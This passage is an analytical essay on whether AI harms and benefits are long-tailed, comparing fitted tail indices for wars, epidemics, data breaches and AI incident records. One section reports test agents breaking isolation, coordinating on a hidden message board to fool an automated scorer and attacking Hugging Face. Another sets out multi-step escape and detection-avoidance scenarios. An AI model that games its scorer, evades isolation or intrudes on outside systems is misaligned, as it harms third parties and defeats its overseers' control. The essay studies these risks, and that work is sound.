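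If the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean of a normally distributed parameter, the chance of crossing it is about 1 in 740. If harm is the square root of the distance past the threshold, measured in standard deviations, the chance that harm exceeds 2 is about 1 in 800 billion. If harm is instead one divided by that distance, the chance that it exceeds 100 is about 1 in 23,000.

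Perrier acknowledges that the result depends on how the parameter is distributed, and that several kinds of decay are possible. A steeper relation between the jump and the harm could also produce a long tail, but if the parameter is normally distributed, harm would have to grow faster than the fourth power of x. Another weakness of the example as a model of catastrophe is that it contains no jump, so harm just past the threshold is close to zero.

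Despite these errors, Perrier's advice to monitor the critical parameter and keep it away from the threshold still holds, because extreme harm can never be more likely than crossing the threshold. Following this advice requires knowing what the parameter is, which Perrier does not specify.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI involved both a shared fault and spread from agent to agent. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, and launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR,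 a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

The shared fault was a set of impossible or nearly impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with different tasks therefore had the same problem, and they worked together on a general way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

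More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon took part. One agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

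The 90% figure covers only agents that were already on the board, and most of the tens of thousands never joined it. It also doesn't show how strongly the agents influenced one another, since agents that run on the same model may make the same choice separately. Whether the cause was influence or a shared model, their choices were not independent. Someone who assumed independence would have estimated the chance that one agent would attack an outside company, raised it to the 700th power, and put the chance of this event at practically zero.

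METR thinks that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. But METR finds it hard to judge how difficult these achievements were, and the agents did not find the general cheat they were looking for during the period it studied. They also got in one another's way, and their effort was pointless because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

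The damage was small compared with what people usually mean by an AI catastrophe. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The damage was limited partly by deliberate action and partly by luck. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July. By then the attack had weakened, because many runs had ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified. METR does not know why they ended. The agents were also after information about a scorer, so they had little reason to destroy anything. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests, though it estimates that they would have alerted its security team more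 than a day before the breach. It did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, after agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

OpenAI described the incident as a warning shot. One of the investigators agreed in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last one we get. The incident shows that shared failure and spread between agents can happen in practice, but a single event of moderate size isn't enough to estimate a tail index.

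### Slow adoption and human bottlenecks

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, whose dangers people can manage by familiar means. If they are right about accidents, the case for a long tail of harm is much weaker.

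They argue that organisations hand over control in stages, requiring a system to perform reliably where less is at stake before it makes consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more power. Firms also have a commercial reason to keep control, because a system that makes too many errors is bad for business. Two of the factors that multiply to produce harm, a high failure rate and wide access, would therefore seldom occur together. The human bottlenecks that slow the gains from AI would also limit how many important systems were exposed to a new fault at once.

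Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that the market punishes poor safety comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led its rivals in both safety and commercial success. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these failures. That is plausible, but crashes are frequent, visible and easy to blame on somebody, so the market can punish a careless firm many times before the firm does enormous harm. Their contrasting case is social media, where harms are hard to attribute and regulators have been slow. The market would have even less chance to punish carelessness before a rare catastrophe, because there may be no earlier warning.

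The Hugging Face incident tests the claim that early failures lead to shutdown and redesign. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, according to the company's technical report, responders traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack began within days. Once the company understood what had happened, it locked away the model and stopped all training related to it. The correction that Narayanan and Kapoor predict came only after the attack, not after the smaller failures that preceded it.

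The model behind most of the attack was also a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. No customer had adopted it, so slow adoption could not have limited the harm. Slow adoption does not restrain criminals either. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in May 2026, in the newsletter that continues their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the harm from misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

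The original essay accepts that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, which is an extreme case of shared failure. It argues that such concentration of power is a bigger problem than the accident, and recommends decentralisation. It also leaves out military AI, so its case for capped harm does not extend to military applications.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and users, a speculative risk. This means that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. The paper's example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question. This uncertainty is a good reason to do the research but a weaker reason to expect little harm in the meantime,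 since a forecaster who gives a 50% chance that the risk is zero should halve the expected harm but leave the shape of the tail unchanged. The behaviour at OpenAI was misaligned by this definition, but predicting a catastrophe from a limited intrusion is still an extrapolation.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is a normal technology. As Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his position, he accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly, but objects that it has abilities even its developers don't expect, so it could quickly become dangerous in many fields. They reply mostly by proposing remedies. They argue that governments should make society more resilient rather than restrict models, because restrictions are burdensome and would constantly erode as rivals match the most advanced systems within months. They concede that governments have been reluctant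 to pay for resilience, so the limit they expect on harm depends partly on investment that may not happen.

### Defenders with AI of their own

AI can lower R and speed up detection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers arrive. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding bugs in open-source software. Other defences do not depend on what an attacker's model can do. Email filters and browser warnings stop phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and firms that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

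At Hugging Face, AI helped staff notice the intrusion, then analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the company's first attempt at the analysis failed because the safety filters on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use a model it could run on its own machines. Similarly, OpenAI's monitors worked well on records of the incident afterwards, but they were not running at the time.

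The tail can stay long even if defenders have the advantage on average. Suppose AI-assisted defence keeps R at 0.5 in 99% of incidents, but the other 1% start in a neglected network where R is 0.99. The average outbreak involves three failures, but that 1% causes a third of all failures and almost every outbreak of more than 1,000. Shortening the tail therefore requires getting good defence to the places that are slowest to adopt it.

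A firm deadline for responding to alerts would shorten the tail more than a faster average response would. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff follow this rule every time, it limits how much an incident can grow after the alert, but not how much it grows before.

### Diversity of models

If the 10,000 firms in the earlier example were divided equally among ten models, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, an average of ten firms would still fail each year. About once a century, 1,000 firms would fail together, but the chance of all 10,000 failing in the same year would be 1 in 10³⁰. Using several models therefore makes large failures more frequent but makes a failure of all the firms at once practically impossible.

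The last figure holds only if the models fail independently. If one fault in ten is common to every model, the chance that all 10,000 firms fail together rises to about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is still a tenth of the chance with a single model. Different models may share training data, software and cloud providers, and may be vulnerable to the same attacks. During the Hugging Face incident, agents running a second OpenAI model joined the same message board and reproduced part of the attack. Both models came from one company, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival companies' models would fail independently.

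A diversity of models is less useful against misuse, because an attacker needs only one suitable model. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of releasing a model that can help with a particular crime, the chance that at least one does is 40%. Having many models may therefore shorten the tail of accidents but lengthen the tail of attacks.

### Catastrophes that need many steps

A large catastrophe usually requires many things to go wrong. An AI system might have to escape its controls, obtain resources, avoid detection and defeat several defences in turn. If there are ten steps and each succeeds independently half the time, the whole sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding. OpenAI recommends overlapping, independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

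Many agents acting together can reduce the advantage. With 700 independent attempts, the 1 in 1,024 sequence succeeds at least once about half the time. Sharing discoveries has a much greater effect. If each agent has a 1% chance of solving each of the ten steps, an agent working alone has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of solving all ten. If 700 agents work on every step and share each solution, the group has a 99% chance. Real agents are less independent than this, since copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, but even partial sharing makes a long sequence a much weaker barrier.

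Detection helps defenders because each attempt risks exposing the rest. If each of the 700 attempts at the 1 in 1,024 sequence also had a 1% chance of alerting someone who stops them all, the chance of success would fall from about one half to 9%. The argument from many steps is therefore much stronger where defenders are watching and can stop every attempt.

Requiring many steps can make catastrophe unlikely without making the tail thin. Suppose each further step multiplies the harm by ten and succeeds with probability q. The chance of completing k steps is q^k and the harm is then 10^k, so the survival function follows a power law with tail index log₁₀(1/q). The index is 0.3 if q is one half and 1 if q is one tenth, and in both cases the mean is infinite unless the number of steps is limited. The tail is thin only if the chance of going further keeps falling as the harm grows, as it would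 if larger incidents drew a faster and stronger response.

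## What records of disasters, cyber losses and AI incidents show

People often compare AI harm with wars, epidemics and thefts of personal data. Most published fits for these harms give a tail index below 1, so the average event would be infinitely large if nothing limited its size. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for AI incidents, so much of the case that AI harm is long-tailed depends on how closely it resembles these other harms.

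Some papers report the tail index α, which is the exponent of the survival function. Others report the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, or a parameter called ξ, which is 1/α. The same tail can therefore be reported as 0.5, 1.5 or 2. Every tail index below is α, and the margins are one standard error.

### Wars

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, counting only battle deaths. He fitted a power law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, choosing the exponent that makes the recorded sizes most probable. The density exponent was 1.53 ± 0.07, so the tail index is 0.53. To check the fit, he simulated many sets of wars from the fitted curve, and 78% of them matched the curve less closely than the real wars did.

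The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths, about 2,100 times as many as the median war, but a war that large is unsurprising under Clauset's curve. If 51 wars are drawn at random from the curve, there is an even chance that the largest kills more than 24 million people.

Five wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as calm. He estimates that this "long peace", which some scholars take as a lasting change, would have to continue for about another century to become statistically significant. If AI harms had as long a tail as war deaths, a few decades without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety.

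*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, goes back much further, covering 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 with more than 3,000 casualties each, including civilians. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for values above a high threshold, to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties. They estimated ξ at 1.50 ± 0.12, which gives a tail index of 0.67. Scaling each toll to today's world population lowers the index slightly, to 0.63. On the scaled figures, the shadow mean for conflicts above 145,000 deaths is 37 million, about twice the recorded average for those conflicts.

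The old figures are rough. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million deaths, and historians often treat a century of campaigns, such as the Mongol invasions, as one event. Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts, 100,000 times, and the index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of cases. This test covers missing wars better than merged ones. But Clauset's data, which are modern and far more consistent, have an even longer tail, so merging is unlikely to be the main cause of the long tail.

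*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines why some wars become so large. It uses yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to calculate the factor by which deaths rose or fell from one year to the next. A tenfold or hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. Longer wars were not reliably deadlier, and models without escalation could not produce wars as large as the real ones. Harm in these wars multiplied over time, which is one of the mechanisms that lengthen tails.

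Civil wars, however, tended to de-escalate once they killed more than about 500 people a year, and very large civil wars are rarer than very large wars between states. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states, but only 18 of those wars lasted long enough to measure, and the finding relies partly on a model.

### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb applied their method to disease in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. They listed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people, and fitted the curve to the 25 that killed more than about 200,000. They estimated ξ at 1.62 ± 0.52, which gives a tail index of 0.62. The shadow mean for these large epidemics is 20 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 14 million.

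The standard error is too large to justify the claim in Taleb (2020), *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, that the tail index is "patently lower than 1". Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a range for ξ of 0.58 to 2.66, or a tail index of 0.4 to 1.7. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, ξ consistently stayed above 1. That test allows for errors in the tolls, but not for the small number of large epidemics.

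Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 events and doubted that they follow a power law. A lognormal fitted all 72 well, whereas a power law was acceptable only for the 43 epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, with a tail index of 0.34. When he simulated epidemics from that lognormal, they looked the same as the real ones on the graphical tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used. Among the 21 deadliest epidemics, the lognormal did not fit significantly better than the power law, so the data don't show which distribution is correct.

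Corral disputes the shape of the tail, but the tail of his lognormal is still long. The logarithm of deaths has a standard deviation of 3.6, which makes the distribution far more extreme than a lognormal with a standard deviation of 2. Even in that milder case, the top 1% of events account for 37% of the total. For an epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people, the chance of more than 100 million deaths, which is near the largest recorded toll, is 3.8% under his power law and 1.6% under his lognormal. The chances of more than a billion deaths are 1.7% and 0.25%, so the gap between the two curves grows from a factor of about two to a factor of about seven.

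The record is also incomplete. It contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years since 2000. If historians recorded the worst epidemics and forgot the milder ones, the tail will look longer than it was. Corral repeated the analysis for 1485 to 2000, which leaves out the Black Death, and got similar results, but he says this shows only that the shorter list is about as incomplete as the full one.

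### Large catastrophes of every kind

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and measures each event by the share of humanity it killed. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event each year. If these events are independent, a count of 11 is compatible with an annual chance anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

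Above that size, the frequency of catastrophes falls roughly in proportion to their severity, so the tail index is about 1. From this, Steinhardt estimates a 0.2% chance per year of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, or about 5% over the next 25 years. That is one event every 500 years, so the estimate depends much more on the fitted curve than on counts of past events. He gives no margin of error for the index. Between death tolls of 0.1% and 1% of humanity, the frequency falls only fourfold, which corresponds to an index of 0.6, perhaps because the lists omit many smaller disasters.

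These records cannot include an event that killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to record it. A count of past human catastrophes therefore cannot provide a base rate for extinction.

### Cyber losses

Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008) studied 956 thefts and losses of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mainly in the United States. The sizes of incidents involving more than about 70,000 records followed a power law with a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The index stayed much the same while the number of incidents rose sharply, and it was similar for businesses, universities, governments and medical institutions.

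Their explanation begins with the wide variation in the sizes of organisations. The number of organisations larger than S falls roughly as 1/S, and the largest losses at an organisation of size S grow as S^1.3. A loss above V therefore requires an organisation larger than about V^(1/1.3), and the chance that an organisation is that large falls as V^(−0.77), close to the measured exponent of 0.7. The match also implies that an intruder who gets in can take a million records almost as easily as a hundred.

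*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) used more data and found an even longer tail. Its estimate of the tail index, based on 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each from 2007 to 2015, fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over that period. These breaches made up less than a tenth of all incidents but accounted for 99% of the stolen records. The study had to exclude nearly 40% of incidents because their sizes were unknown.

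Wheatley and colleagues also found signs of an upper limit on the size of a breach, at about 200 million records in 2015, and expected it to grow by half in five years. Yahoo later disclosed that a 2013 breach had exposed all three billion of its accounts, more than ten times the estimated limit. The breach predated their estimate but was not yet in the data.

Cyber losses look less extreme when measured in money. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023) fitted several distributions to the known costs of 3,978 cyber incidents and found that a lognormal fitted each type of incident best. A lognormal is still long-tailed, but its mean is finite. The sample is less than 5% of the 84,373 incidents in the data, and incidents with a published cost may differ from the rest.

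*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) reports a power law for thefts from cryptocurrency systems, with an exponent of 1.33. The tail index is 1.33 if that exponent refers to the survival function, but only 0.33 if it refers to the density. The paper's own test also counts against the fit, with a p-value below 0.001, which ordinarily means that data like these would be very unlikely if the fitted curve were right. The concentration of losses is clearer than the exponent, since fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the money lost.

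None of these studies measures a cyber catastrophe that hits many companies at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) says nobody had published a good estimate of the tail for such events, because there have been too few. The paper finds a power law plausible for losses at single companies, then extends it to catastrophes of $100 billion or more, assuming that single-company and catastrophe losses come from one distribution.

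| Harm | Source | Fitted above | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths in wars between states, 1823–2003 | Clauset | 7,061 deaths | 0.53 ± 0.07 |
| Casualties in conflicts, AD 1–2015 | *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* | 25,000 casualties | 0.67 ± 0.05 |
| Deaths in epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* | 200,000 deaths | 0.62 ± 0.20 |
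| Deaths in the same epidemics | Corral | 33,000 deaths | 0.34 ± 0.05, but a lognormal fits as well or better |
| Share of humanity killed, since 1500 | *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* | 1% of humanity | About 1, no margin given |
| Records lost per incident, 2000–2008 | Maillart and Sornette | 70,000 records | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Records lost per incident, 2007–2015 | Wheatley and colleagues | 50,000 records | 0.57 falling to 0.37, with an upper limit |

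### Dragon kings

Extending a curve from small events to large ones assumes that the same mechanism produces both. Didier Sornette, who co-wrote both studies of data breaches, coined the term "dragon king" for an extreme event that breaks this assumption. One of his examples is Paris. Centuries of centralised government concentrated people and power there, making it much larger than the curve through France's other cities predicts. He also cites stock-market crashes. Most falls in share prices follow one curve, but the largest are far bigger than it predicts, because traders start to copy one another's selling.

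If dragon kings occur, a curve that fits past incidents well can badly underestimate the chance of extreme losses. Suppose ordinary AI incidents follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, so that one in a million does at least 10,000 times the minimum harm. Suppose also that one incident in 10,000 is a shared failure of a major model, which always does at least that much harm. The true chance of that much harm is then about a hundred times what the curve predicts. A record of 1,000 incidents would have a 90% chance of containing no shared failure, and the curve would then fit the record well.

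The study of cryptocurrency thefts excludes more than $70 billion lost when the currency Terra and the exchange FTX collapsed. This is reasonable because the study is about when emergency powers could stop a theft, and they could not have stopped these economic failures. But using its curve to estimate the worst possible year in cryptocurrency would miss the largest losses. Similarly, the record of wars contains no nuclear exchange. Clauset's curve is consistent with the Second World War, but it may understate how deadly a war could be if a new mechanism caused most of the deaths.

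Sornette argues that dragon kings can be more predictable than other extremes, because a distinct mechanism may produce distinct warning signs. For AI, someone would first have to identify the mechanism. Counting how many firms depend on each model, for example, could reveal the danger of a shared failure before one occurs.

### What AI incident databases contain

The three most commonly cited collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC repository. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that each defines an incident differently and that all depend on public reports. AIAAIC's definition requires that the event "becomes public". If a bank loses money because of a faulty model and doesn't disclose it, the loss may never appear in any of them.

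Counts of AI incidents are rising fast. In *Understanding AI risk* (2026), the insurance economist Martin Eling examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. He found annual growth rates of 29.7% to 62.2%, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. At those rates, the number of reports doubles every 1.4 to 2.7 years. Eling warns that the growth reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting and database coverage, as well as any change in risk.

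He also found that, in the OECD's data, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This fits the idea that people who can intervene keep incidents small. The difference may also arise because the systems that run unsupervised are of different kinds from those that are supervised. An unsupervised vehicle, for example, can injure someone more easily than a supervised program that screens documents.

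The July 2026 proposal *Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to separate risk from use. It combines four measures of incidents with advanced AI into one index and five measures of use, such as active users and business spending, into another. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Leaving out any one of the nine measures gives a fall of between 69% and 89%. Leaving out two still gives a fall in 35 of the 36 possible combinations.

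The direction of the trend is therefore fairly robust to the choice of measures, but it is less clear what the index measures. Besides reports from the AI Incident Database, it includes lawsuits, accounts that Anthropic banned, and reports of child abuse material that OpenAI and Anthropic sent to the authorities. Stricter moderation would raise the index even if the products became safer, and a copyright suit over training data raises it even when no product has failed in use. Unreported incidents would make the trend look better than it is. The paper describes the data as too noisy and the period as too short for strong conclusions.

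The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the lead author. Many of the co-authors work for insurers and brokers, and others work for OpenAI and Anthropic. The company benefits if readers conclude that AI is becoming reliable enough to insure but dangerous enough to need insurance, which is roughly what the proposal concludes. This is a reason to have the analysis checked independently, although the authors explain how they built the index and list its flaws.

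Even if the fall in incidents relative to use is real, it does not make a very large loss less likely. Over the two years, use grew about nineteenfold and incidents grew nearly fourfold. If the distribution of severity stayed the same, the yearly chance of an incident above any very high severity threshold also rose nearly fourfold.

The evidence that the largest losses are growing consists of examples. Besides Air Canada and Google, the proposal cites a growing number of lawsuits over deaths and suggests that each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. These are claims and predictions, not paid losses. If severity followed a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, a nearly fourfold rise in the number of incidents would make the expected largest loss about 2.4 times as big, even with no change in the tail.

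### Why nobody has measured the tail of AI harm

Fitting a severity distribution requires many incidents with losses measured in the same unit. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Giudici and colleagues used to measure concentration, covers 1,498 incidents and rates each one on ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to damage to democracy. But the ratings are ordinal. An incident rated 4 is worse than one rated 3, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad, and a tail index depends on how much worse it is.

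The closest published fit measures how much news coverage AI incidents receive, rather than how much harm they do. *RiskNet* (2026) sorted about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and fitted a power law to the number of reports per incident. The exponent was 2.53. If it refers to the density, as is usual for such fits, the tail index would be 1.53. A few incidents therefore attract much of the coverage. But coverage can differ greatly from harm, since a chatbot's embarrassing remark can produce hundreds of articles and hurt almost no one, and a faulty medical system may hurt many patients before any journalist notices.

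*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, compares its categories of loss with 10,037 public cyber incidents, and all but one fit at least one category. The paper treats this as evidence that the categories are sensible, but explicitly does not use the cyber records to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims. The same caution is right for the exponents above. Wars and data breaches show that long tails are possible where similar mechanisms operate, but averaging their exponents would not give an estimate for AI.

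### How well each comparison carries over

Cyber losses are the closest match for failures of AI products, because they involve the same companies, networks and attackers. Maillart and Sornette's explanation also applies well to AI, because AI providers vary enormously in size too. The comparison is weaker for failures that need no attacker, such as biased decisions or bad predictions. Eling treats these failures as a main difference between AI risk and cyber risk.

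The most extreme cyber exponents come from counts of stolen records, and harm may grow more slowly than the number of records. If the cost of a breach grew as the square root of the records stolen, a tail index of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for money, and the mean cost would be finite. The lognormal fit to known costs is therefore a better guide to financial losses from AI than the fits to stolen records, even though its sample is small and selective.

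Epidemics are the natural comparison for AI systems that copy themselves or pass faulty instructions to one another. Taleb points out that the growth rate of an epidemic can be thin-tailed even though the number of deaths follows a power law, because deaths depend exponentially on the growth rate. If two outbreaks of equal size grow continuously for 20 weeks, one at a rate of 0.5 a week and the other at 0.6, the second ends up about seven times as large as the first. A small error in estimating how fast an AI failure spreads could therefore make a forecast of the damage badly wrong.

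Software also differs from disease in ways that could change the index in either direction. A provider can disconnect a faulty model everywhere within minutes, which no health authority can do with a virus. But copies of one model all share the same weaknesses, whereas people vary in their immunity, and software can spread around the world in seconds. The historical record comes mostly from centuries of slow travel and poor medicine, so its exponents may not apply even to future epidemics.

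Wars are most relevant when people use AI against one another or when an AI system works against the people trying to control it. An opponent can look for the weakest defence and respond to each countermeasure, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did on a small scale. Wars are a poor comparison for ordinary accidents, which nobody intends. Civil wars have fewer very large cases than wars between states. The tail for AI conflicts might resemble that of civil wars if governments and companies responded more forcefully as an incident grew.

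All three comparisons start from harms already known for their extremes, which could bias the answer towards a long tail. Steinhardt also considered technological disasters but left them out because they had killed far fewer people than wars, famines or epidemics. Many technologies have spread around the world without causing a catastrophe as large as those he studied, which is evidence that AI's harm will stay limited if AI is like other technologies. Steinhardt thinks AI is more like the causes of past catastrophes, because it can copy itself, adapt quickly, coordinate and perhaps seek power. His argument is strongest for systems that people have seen spread or coordinate without permission. It gives little reason to expect a long tail of harm from a program that sorts job applications, unless many employers use the same one.

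## Whether the benefits of AI are long-tailed

A few discoveries may account for most of AI's benefit, just as a few disasters may account for most of its harm. Harms from separate accidents add up, but a better way of doing something replaces the old one, so only the best idea found so far matters for any given purpose. The benefit of AI helping people search through more ideas therefore depends on how quickly the best idea improves as the number of ideas grows.

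### The best of many ideas

In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum modelled research as repeated draws of ideas from a probability distribution, where an idea's value is the productivity it would make possible. Suppose S(x) is the probability that a draw has a value greater than x. The best value in K independent draws, Z, then roughly satisfies S(Z) = 1/K, because about one draw in K is that good. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones makes this precise by proving that as K grows, the distribution of K × S(Z) approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1, for any continuous distribution of idea values.

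The value of the best idea therefore grows as K^(1/α) if values follow a power law with tail index α, but only as the logarithm of K if they follow an exponential distribution. The table shows how much this value increases if AI raises the number of ideas tried from a million to a billion, using the point where S(Z) = 1/K as the value of the best idea.

| Distribution of the value of ideas | Improvement in the best idea |
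|---|---|
| Normal, with mean zero | 1.3 times |
| Exponential | 1.5 times |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 10 times |
| Lognormal, standard deviation of the logarithm 2 | 12 times |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 100 times |

Kortum concluded that steady economic growth requires a power-law tail. If the number of draws grows by 3% a year and the tail exponent α is 1.5, productivity grows by 2% a year. With an exponential tail, the same search would add a constant amount to productivity each year, and the growth rate would fall towards zero.

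### Steady growth from thin tails

Jones gets steady growth without a power law by treating ideas as recipes. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and forty make about a trillion. The logarithm of the number of recipes is proportional to N, so if the productivity of recipes is exponentially distributed, the productivity of the best recipe also grows in proportion to N. If the number of ingredients that researchers have explored grows by 2% a year, so does productivity. If the productivity of recipes is normally distributed, growth is half as fast.

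The two models predict very different gains from AI. In Kortum's model, with α at 1.5, a thousandfold increase in draws makes the best idea 100 times as good. In Jones's model, adding just ten ingredients increases the number of recipes a thousandfold, but improves the best recipe by only 1% if researchers have already explored 1,000 ingredients. To double productivity, AI would have to double the number of ingredients, which means squaring the number of recipes. In both models, a single jump in research capacity raises productivity once, and growth stays faster only if capacity keeps growing faster.

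If researchers searched every combination of ingredients, lognormal idea values would make the growth rate keep rising, and a power law would make productivity explode. American incomes have grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Either researchers examine far fewer combinations than Jones supposes, or the values of ideas have a thinner tail than a lognormal. Some long tails are still consistent with steady growth. For example, a survival function of e^(−√x) falls more slowly than any exponential, but productivity would still grow steadily, at twice the growth rate of the number of ingredients.

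Patent counts offer a rough test. Under a power law, each new record is on average a proportional improvement, so a constant number of records a year is enough for steady growth. This fit Kortum's evidence that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Under a thin tail, each record is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth requires more records each year. By 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 patents a year, 186,000 of them for American inventions. Jones calculates that economic growth would have become eight times as fast if each patent were still a proportional improvement.

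He takes this as support for thin tails, but it is only modest evidence. Changes in the law may mean that a patent now represents a smaller advance than it did in 1980. A text-based measure of breakthrough patents avoids some of this problem. It rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century but was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. The evidence that inventors work by combining existing technologies is stronger. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) finds that new technology codes, the labels examiners give to kinds of technology, have become rarer in US patents while new combinations of codes have continued to multiply. That supports Jones's account of the search but doesn't show how the values of the results are distributed.

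Most combinations are also worthless. The economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them were "like chicken ice cream". Jones replies that people can discard such ideas at a glance. If he is right, AI will help most with combinations that look promising but take time to test.

### Uncertain growth and long-tailed incomes

AI could also speed up growth by doing research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) gives a condition for this. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when every input that investment can increase, such as machinery, rises by 1%. Let r be the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. If r + d exceeds 1, growth in the model keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite at a finite date. A 2020 estimate of r is about 0.32, so d has to exceed 0.68. Today d is well below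 that, because people do much of the work and investment can't increase their number. If AI could replace all of them, d would be close to 1.

Even moderate uncertainty about the growth rate makes beliefs about future income long-tailed, although no real economy can become infinite. With continuous compounding, 40 years of growth at 2% a year makes people 2.2 times as rich, while growth at 10% makes them 55 times as rich. If a forecaster's beliefs about the growth rate follow a normal distribution, their beliefs about future income follow a lognormal distribution, which is long-tailed.

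### Bottlenecks

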